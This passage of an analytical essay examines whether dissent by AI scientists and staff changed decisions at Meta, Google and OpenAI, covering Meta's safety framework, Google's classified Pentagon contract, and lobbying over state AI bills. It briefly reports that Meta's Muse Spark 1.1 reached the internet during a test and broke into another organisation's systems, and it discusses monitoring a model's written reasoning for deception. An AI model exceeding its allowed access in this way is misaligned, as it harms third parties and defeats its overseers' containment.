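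Meta added loss of control in the second version of the framework, which it announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). LeCun had left by then, and Zhao had been chief scientist for eight months. California's SB 53 is a more likely cause than the change of scientists. The law had taken effect in January, and it also covers models that evade their developer's control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the law's terms when it promises a channel for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk.

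Under the framework, Meta tests a model before adding safeguards and rates it "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A high rating means releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping skilled attackers obtain a biological weapon. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A critical rating also restricts further development, but only until the risk is within "acceptable levels", a vague term that gives Meta wide discretion over when to lift the restrictions.

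Wang, as chief AI officer, gives final approval. Yue, as director of alignment and risk, runs the assessments and can ask for more tests or safeguards. The framework's accountability section gives the chief scientist no such role. So Yue's signature on the letter may matter more than Zhao's for what Meta releases, even though Zhao's signature got the headlines.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged Muse Spark's remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta's own AI assistant. On 9 July, Meta (2026) reported that the risk rating for its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, was high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The rating for loss of control was moderate or lower both before and after safeguards. Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another organisation's systems.

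Fortune reported that Irregular, the outside company running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. The incident was therefore partly a human failure to contain the model, and it doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. But control includes keeping a model contained. In a letter to Zuckerberg on 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and its rules for deciding when testers may weaken a model's safeguards.

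At least a dozen of Meta's signers listed job titles in security, alignment, preparedness or safety, and the July report lists teams for preparedness, alignment and AI security. The framework promises Yue "sufficient" staff, money and computing power but sets no amounts. Without a figure for Meta's safety investment before July 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether it rose after the letter.

Independent grades don't help either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president wants a pause on advanced AI, has outside experts grade the main AI companies on safety. They gave Meta an F in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025. The grade rose after Meta published its first framework, and all three grades predate Zhao's signature.

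In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced in an essay that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Under the April framework, the board had only general oversight of the company's compliance. If the letter had any effect, this change is the most likely one, since it limits management and came 13 days later.

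It is still a weak candidate. The letter called for international tools and Zhao called for thoughtfulness, but neither mentioned Meta's board. The essay appeared five days after Meta disclosed its break-in, which gave Zuckerberg a separate reason to offer reassurance. He also controls Meta, as he acknowledges in the essay, so directors who blocked a release would be defying the person with the most say over whether they keep their seats. Zhao works directly with him and may have argued for the change in private, but there is no public evidence that he did.

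### Did Meta's policies change?

On 18 July 2025, a week before Zhao became chief scientist, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that helps AI companies show they are following the AI Act. Kaplan said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed it. Zhao signed the pacing letter about a year after Kaplan's announcement. No public evidence connects either chief scientist with Meta's decision on the code or shows that the letter led Meta to reconsider.

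After the letter, Meta moved towards wider release of open weights. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). It also planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). Axios had already reported in April that Meta would resume open releases (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026), so this was not a reply to Zhao.

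Meta's policy has gone from open to closed and back in about two years, under two chief scientists with very different fears. Meta closed its models after LeCun, its best-known defender of openness, had left, and began opening them again while Zhao was warning of unprecedented risks. Competition explains these changes better than the scientists' views do. Zuckerberg presented the August releases as a way to challenge Chinese open models, which were getting close to the American ones. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him about the value of open source but said that only Meta would win if everyone used its systems.

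Zuckerberg has not changed his position on pacing. In September, soon after state lawmakers urged the companies to agree on a coordinated slowdown, he rejected the idea, arguing that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He said a company with safety concerns could pause on its own, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

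Meta's own delay is his best evidence, because the company waited, apparently without any agreement with its rivals. The delay can't be counted as a result of the letter, though, because it had lasted "months" by the middle of September and so probably began before 28 July. His August essay also makes it hard to rely on such restraint in general. He wrote there that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", and the letter's signers say this pressure keeps companies from slowing down alone.

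By October Meta had caught up with the leading companies. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, concluded that this had ended any hope of pacing, since a coordinated effort fails if one participant won't comply. That is true of voluntary agreements, but the letter was addressed to the US government, which could bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed. If it ever does, Zhao's signature may prove to have influenced the government more than it has influenced Meta.

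## Did protest by Google's research leaders change its decisions?

Google staff asked for a specific decision, so their influence is easier to judge than that of Meta's scientists. In 2026 they wanted the company to refuse the Pentagon's terms for classified AI work, but Google accepted them. A staff protest in 2018 had ended a Google military contract. The 2026 protest had a more eminent supporter in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly condemned some of the uses that staff feared.

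### What the 2018 protest won

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In June 2018 Google published its first AI Principles. They ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, but not other military work. Later that year Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

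So the protest ended one contract and produced a rule that helped to decide another. It did not stop Maven, which Palantir took over.

In the same year, Dean and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. It was a personal promise that Google could not cancel.

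In February 2025, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its written policy. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind staff had signed a letter the year before asking Google to drop its military contracts. The letter had no visible effect. The removal weakened any later protest, because staff could no longer say that a weapons contract broke the policy.

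### Gebru and Hinton

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender. They argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from the web text they learn from, and write so fluently that readers credit them with an understanding they lack. Google told its employees in the group to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google ended her employment at once and said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her.

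Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, defended the decision. He told staff that the paper fell below the company's standard for publication because it ignored too much relevant work, for instance on making models more efficient. Academic reviewers often make this complaint, but they usually ask for revisions. The paper's outside reviewers accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google. In February 2021 the company promised clearer rules for reviewing research and for handling sensitive departures. That month it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. In May it announced a plan to double its responsible AI research staff to about 200.

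The protest over Gebru probably led Google to add staff and new procedures, which is more than most dissent at AI companies has achieved. But her team lost both of its leaders, and managers kept the power to block papers. Google's reputation among AI ethics researchers also suffered, and the conference that published Gebru's paper suspended Google's sponsorship that year.

Geoffrey Hinton left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and his departure was much gentler. He said that the company had "acted very responsibly" and asked it for nothing. His warning reached far beyond the company, but there is no sign that it altered Google's research review or its safety budget. DeepMind published a framework for catastrophic risks a year later, but the timing is better explained by the frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic already had and by the Seoul summit, where governments were about to ask for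 such frameworks. Hinton's praise also limited any harm to Google's reputation. In 2025, however, he criticised the company for reversing its position on military AI.

### Dean's public stand

By February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Late that month, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance was unconstitutional and had "a chilling effect on freedom of expression". According to Transformer, he added that surveillance systems are prone to political misuse. He also reaffirmed his 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, but neither statement committed Google to anything.

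Google's AI staff saw an opening, and within days more than 100 of them wrote to Dean asking him to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed the same red lines, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. Alex Turner, who wrote the letter, says about 250 people eventually signed it. He later regretted asking for protection from surveillance only for Americans. He had done so to match Anthropic's position, but came to think it conceded too much before any bargaining had begun.

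On 9 March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI signed it in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, they argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Dean was taking a risk, since Google was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. But the brief was about the government's treatment of a rival and made no demands of Google. Google filed no brief of its own, though Microsoft did.

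The brief's one reported effect was on the Pentagon. On 18 March the New York Times wrote that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Maven. A former official said that the employees' part in the brief had added to this worry. Turner recruited Dean and nearly half of the other Google signers, and he thinks his campaign made the Pentagon more hesitant.

That may have slowed the deal. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Google took two months longer. The hesitation could also have worked against the protesters, because a supplier whose reliability is in doubt has a reason to offer looser terms. No public evidence shows whether either happened.

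### What Google signed

On Monday 27 April staff sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. Between 560 and more than 600 people signed it, depending on the count, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Staff argued that because classified networks are not connected to the public internet, Google could not see what the military asked its models or how it used the answers. They concluded that only refusing the work could guarantee that Google would have no part in the harms they feared.

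Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The two sides had been negotiating for weeks, so a letter sent on the last day was unlikely to change the terms.

The deal amended an existing $200 million contract. As reported, its main terms were these:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful governmental purpose".
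- Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, and is not intended for either.
- The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations.
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

The second term looks like the red line staff wanted, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable duty, whereas "shall not" would. In his reading, the last term also obliges Google to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with a lawful use. Mass surveillance can be lawful, for example when agencies buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system analyse it.

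OpenAI's contract appears stricter than Google's. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The comparison is provisional because outsiders have seen only parts of either contract.

The deal also matters for the risk of people losing control of AI. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Turner expects DeepMind's case for the safety of its advanced models to depend heavily on this. He argues that nobody with the right training would read that reasoning on an isolated military network unless the Pentagon built up its own team. He is guessing at how the system is set up, but if Google has no connection to the network, its safety staff cannot read the model's reasoning there.

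### Walker's defence, and what staff had been told

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended the work in a memo to staff the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from the technology. He listed earlier classified work on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He said Google's approach was in line with that of other major laboratories, and added that governments could already use open-source AI for national security.

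The last point is the weakest, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to negotiate for Google's models if open ones met its needs. The earlier work on translation and healthcare is a fair precedent for secrecy, but it had known purposes, while this contract allows any lawful use. Walker's strongest argument is that Google and its critics agreed on the two forbidden uses, though they disagreed about whether Google should be able to enforce those limits.

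Staff were also angry about the process. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in and had urged employees to trust them. Turner's account matches this, though he may be the same researcher.

Google did not announce the signing internally, and employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. Dean said nothing about the contract that day. He and Pichai both posted to celebrate the 20th anniversary of Google Translate.

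### Turner's counterproposal

Turner resigned after the deal and published a long account of his campaign that summer. He has a grievance and thinks highly of his own plan, but he did not leave for a competitor, and he reports his failures in detail.

The campaign began in January, after federal immigration agents shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. It soon widened to the Pentagon. He reasoned that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but could not easily replace its few best scientists. He thought a group of those scientists could easily break up, because the company could offer large bonuses to some and leave the rest unsure whether to go through with it. So he built his plan around one person, Dean, who co-led the work on Google's Gemini models and had already made a public pledge.

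Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page counterproposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Its proposed contract language banned untargeted profiling of people and AI targeting without human control, but permitted uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by ten days at most. Google's cloud business, which sells to the Pentagon, would get two of the body's seven seats. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have to disclose when it did. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law thought well of the draft.

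Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private, so Dean's side of it is unknown. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed keen but said an answer would take months. The senior staff did not reply to his last message. Turner acknowledges that they may have had a legitimate reason he doesn't know about.

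Hassabis has defended a different approach. Turner quotes him as doubting that a governance board would make the right choice "when it came to the crunch" and preferring to have trusted people at the table. Turner replies that those people face the same pressures as a board, are less transparent, and have shares in the company to protect. The contract supports Turner's argument, since Hassabis was at the table and the limits are still unenforceable. The terms might have been worse without him, but it is hard to see by how much.

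Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable would have produced at least one binding limit. This inference is shaky because in January the Pentagon had given all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. If so, Google could only sign or refuse, and even a serious threat from Dean might not have changed the contract.

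### Was the drone contest a victory for the protesters?

The day after the signing, news broke that Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google had notified the government on 11 February, about two weeks before Dean's post and the letter to him, so neither can have caused the withdrawal. Some coverage nevertheless presented the deal and the withdrawal as a single decision.

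Google gave the government a different reason for withdrawing, a lack of "resourcing", and its spokesperson did not answer questions about the ethics review. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed that Google withdrew, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the full report.

The 2018 staff protest over Maven may deserve some credit. Google set up its formal review of sensitive projects that year to apply the principles that followed the protest. If the ethics review did decide the matter, part of what staff won then still worked after Google dropped its written pledge, and could catch a project with an obvious military purpose. Reviewers have much less to examine in a contract for general access to a model, because nobody at Google knows in advance what the customer will do with it.

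### Why 2018 turned out differently

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Analysing drone footage | Any lawful purpose on classified networks |
| Value | A few million dollars | Amendment to a $200 million contract |
| Employees who signed | About 4,000 | About 600 at first, later around 1,000 |
| Company's written policy | None on weapons until after the protest | Pledge against weapons removed in 2025 |
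| Rivals | Others took over when Google left | OpenAI and xAI had already agreed |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed |

Workers had lost bargaining power. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname. She said layoffs had weakened staff and Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. One DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had never heard of the letter to Pichai. Turner found his signatories by writing privately to each person who had put a heart on his posts in a discussion channel. Staff also knew that Google had fired more than two dozen people in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

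Google's growing interest in Pentagon business explains its 2026 decision better than competition does, since rivals were also willing to take over Maven and Google still gave it up. Since 2022 Google had held a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and by March 2026 it was supplying AI agents for the department's unclassified work. Refusing in 2026 would have put this large and growing business at risk, whereas Maven was a small contract.

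The government had also cancelled Anthropic's contracts when it refused, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That label threatened Anthropic's sales to every business that worked with the military. Google had faced no such threat in 2018. Its decision to sign is therefore poor evidence that managers had stopped caring what staff thought, because they may have cared but feared the Pentagon more.

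Thousands of employees across Google had opposed Maven, while the 2026 protest was smaller and also led mainly from DeepMind. In the Financial Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), one organiser there claimed "almost total consensus" against the classified work. The organisers hoped that senior scientists would make up for the smaller numbers. For that to work, at least one of those scientists probably had to threaten to leave Google if the protest failed, and no research leader is known to have done so.

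Dean's departure in August suggests that he did have leverage. He left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments (Ramesh, 2026, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). Three other eminent scientists went with him. Google's shares fell by as much as 5 percent that day, according to *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*, on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The fall may partly reflect the reorganisation Google announced at the same time. Still, if investors cared that much about losing Dean and his colleagues, Pichai would probably have taken a threat to leave seriously in April.

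Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information connects his leaving with the Pentagon. Alphabet is investing in Dean's new company and supplying it with computing power, which looks more like a friendly parting than a protest. Hassabis, who had helped to announce the end of the weapons pledge, succeeded Dean as Google's chief scientist.

### After the contract

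Several less famous people did leave over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as to the Pentagon deal (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for classified military work and for developing superintelligence safely (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

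None of this has changed the contract. Shane Legg and Anca Dragan signed the pacing letter in July, but it did not mention military use.

Google did allow more freedom to criticise it by dropping its lifetime non-disparagement clause for new hires. Liguori spoke to the press despite having the clause in her contract, and *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force the change. As at OpenAI in 2024, the concession was easy to make, because it cost Google no revenue and did not anger the Pentagon.

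DeepMind's British staff are now trying to form a union to gain power that doesn't depend on a famous scientist. They began the drive in May, and Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, wrote that it could create the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. After talks with management failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

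The vote had not yet been held on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the number of staff it would cover at 1,200. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Winning the vote would not guarantee that right, because British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could still decline to negotiate about military work.

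## Do a company's policy positions follow its scientists?

Google's staff were trying to change a contract, which binds only one company. A law also binds competitors, so what a company asks of legislators can matter more than any contract it signs. Scientists and engineers at Microsoft and OpenAI have spoken up for regulation while their companies, or people close to those companies, reportedly worked against it. OpenAI has since moved much closer to what its safety researchers wanted, but it is hard to show that they caused the change.

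### What Eric Horvitz said

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that states already had dozens of AI laws, covering issues such as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. On 18 June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Within days the Guardian reported that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had said the ban would "hold us back".

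He probably hadn't. The Guardian amended the article on 24 June and said in a note that it had summarised him incorrectly. The headline is now *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*.

At a meeting of AI researchers, Horvitz said it was up to scientists to talk to government agencies, including those that might be making statements against regulation. He said that "guidance, regulation… reliability, controls, are part of advancing the field" and were "making the field go faster, in many ways". He warned against "bumper stickers that say no regulation because it's going to slow us down", saying that regulation could speed the field up if "done properly".

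The mistake came from punctuating a spoken sentence. In the first version, "this" meant the absence of regulation, so Horvitz seemed to be attacking the ban. In the amended version, he is disagreeing with officials who say regulation will "hold us back." The amended version is almost certainly right, because his remark about bumper stickers makes the same point.

The Guardian also removed a quotation in which Horvitz supposedly said that bans on regulation "could be at odds with making good progress". The correction note doesn't explain why. If he did say that about bans, he came closer to criticising the proposal than the correction suggests.

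The original claim still circulates despite the correction. Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist* says in its headline that Horvitz thinks a lack of regulation will "hold us back", and it presents Microsoft's lobbying as directly contradicting his view.

### How far Microsoft disagreed with him

The evidence about the lobbying is also less direct than usually suggested. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which summarises the Financial Times report, names one lobbyist, Chip Pickering, who heads INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include all four companies. None of the four would comment, according to AppleInsider. A company can belong to an association without agreeing with everything it lobbies for, though Microsoft could have said it disagreed and chose not to.

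In a statement to the Guardian for the amended article, Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, said the country could not afford "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Microsoft therefore supported federal preemption, meaning national rules that override state ones, for the safety and security of frontier models. Humphries wanted states to keep their powers in areas they had traditionally regulated. The proposed ban was much broader, covering almost any state law on AI models or automated decisions.

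Humphries's statement is compatible with what Horvitz said, because a person can believe that good regulation speeds up progress and also want Congress to write it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar argument two years earlier in written testimony to the Senate, saying that accountability would allow people to put AI to work more broadly (Smith, 2023). Horvitz's view was close to the company's position, and he was still calling for AI governance in February 2026, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026).

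Some tension remains, because the ban would have removed state laws, which made up most of the existing regulation, and Congress had no national safety law ready to replace them. Anyone who thinks, as Horvitz does, that regulation helps the field had a good reason to oppose the ban, but he isn't known to have done so publicly.

The ban failed anyway. Its supporters first tied it to a $500 million infrastructure fund, then offered to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's safety online. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the one vote to keep it may have been a mistake, according to Perrigo and Chow (2025) in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. They credit a revolt by some Republican senators, conservative activists and about 140 mostly left-leaning advocacy groups. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump warned states in December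 not to regulate AI, but that six months later they were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled.

### Who decides what a company lobbies for

Microsoft's published rules for its political activity in the United States show why a chief scientist has little formal say. The head of US government affairs manages the work and reports to the company's president, who reports to the chief executive. A committee of employees, some from outside government affairs, makes the daily decisions about political spending, and outside lawyers review those decisions. A board committee oversees the whole process and receives reports twice a year. The part of the rules that assigns these responsibilities gives none to the chief scientific officer.

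Horvitz may well be consulted, and a chief executive who trusts him may listen, but the people he advises also have to weigh what a law would cost and whether it could pass. A scientist can say whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but most lobbying is about questions this doesn't settle, such as whether California or Congress should write the rule, or who should pay when a company breaks it.

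Scientists are a further step removed from the positions of trade associations. To change INCOMPAS's position, Horvitz would have had to persuade Microsoft's lobbyists, who would then have had to persuade the other members. Companies use associations partly because nobody can easily tell which member wanted what.

Shareholders have a more formal way to challenge a company's policy positions than its scientists do, since they can put a proposal to a vote. In 2021 a congregation of Catholic nuns that owned Microsoft shares asked the board to report on whether the company's lobbying matched its stated principles, including those on AI. Microsoft reached an agreement with them and promised better disclosure, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors*. Such disclosure helps outsiders spot contradictions, but it doesn't give the company's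 scientists a vote on its positions.

### California's first attempt

The dispute over California's SB 1047 in 2024 was a clearer case, because OpenAI opposed the bill in its own name. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, a threshold that few if any models had reached. In its final form, the bill required developers of such models to:

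- write, publish and follow a plan for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules.

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models. Wiener replied that companies could not escape the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to anyone doing business there. He agreed that ideally Congress would act, but doubted that it would.

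Sam Altman had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, so OpenAI could say that it had always wanted federal rules. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former employees who had signed *A Right to Warn*, objected that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that a real bill existed.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as making biological weapons easier to obtain, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after winning several amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

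Eminent scientists were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Yann LeCun opposed it, so a company that wanted to follow scientists would have had to choose which ones. Meta's position matched that of LeCun, its chief scientist.

OpenAI had not changed its position by the time Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller one used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous. The employees had addressed one of the industry's complaints, the feasibility of testing, but the governor rejected the bill for a different reason.

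Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. OpenAI now counts SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but this overstates its support. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a company as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

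### OpenAI's president and his staff back opposing campaigns

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the group began with more than $100 million in pledges and aimed to defeat politicians who it thought would hold back the AI industry. The group says it supports federal rules and opposes only those that would stifle innovation.

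Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier AI safety. He narrowly lost the primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, but groups that favour stricter rules spent more than $19 million supporting him.

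OpenAI's staff objected well before the vote. One employee told Transformer that colleagues pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. They were also unhappy that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

On 1 June OpenAI said in a statement that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher there, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

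The statement was incomplete. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that Lehane advised on setting up the group. OpenAI confirms this but says he has no current role. The head of an affiliated nonprofit also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, which OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny. The nonprofit's head may have said "OpenAI" when he meant the Brockmans, but OpenAI says they didn't fund his nonprofit either.

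Some employees went further and donated to the opposing side. In July, seven of them were reported to have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

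| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump | $25 million |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 |
| Cerón Uribe | Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $200,000 |
| People naming OpenAI as their employer | Campaigns of Bores, Wiener and another candidate, Manny Rutinel | About $220,000 |

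The figure for MAGA Inc. comes from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, and those for the employees come from Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The employees' gifts total about $635,000, roughly a fortieth of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future alone. By the end of June, Leading the Future had raised $75.8 million, about 100 times the roughly $742,000 raised by Guardrails Alliance.

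Anthropic's donors were much more united. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and five of his employees gave it $2.2 million between them, according to Mission Local.

### The $25 million that never came

Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the Brockmans in 2026. In June, ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". The message became public when the New York Times reported it on 30 September.

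Lovely (2026) credits the staff in the headline, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, and Guardrails Alliance gives them partial credit. Brockman's own words support this view, since he mentioned the effect on colleagues when he told them about the money.

But the donation was already late when the meeting with Lehane took place in May. Leading the Future had said in February that it would arrive by the end of March. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Outsiders can't tell whether he had doubts before most of the pressure came or had been hearing complaints since the winter.

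If the complaints persuaded him, they cost Leading the Future about 40 times what the employees donated to its opponents. Complaining to a colleague would then have been a far better use of their position than donating. The effect on the elections was probably smaller than the sum suggests, because Leading the Future had plenty of other money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also reports that most of the spending by crypto and AI super PACs in November's competitive races went to candidates who lost.

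### Did OpenAI's lobbying change, or only its statements?

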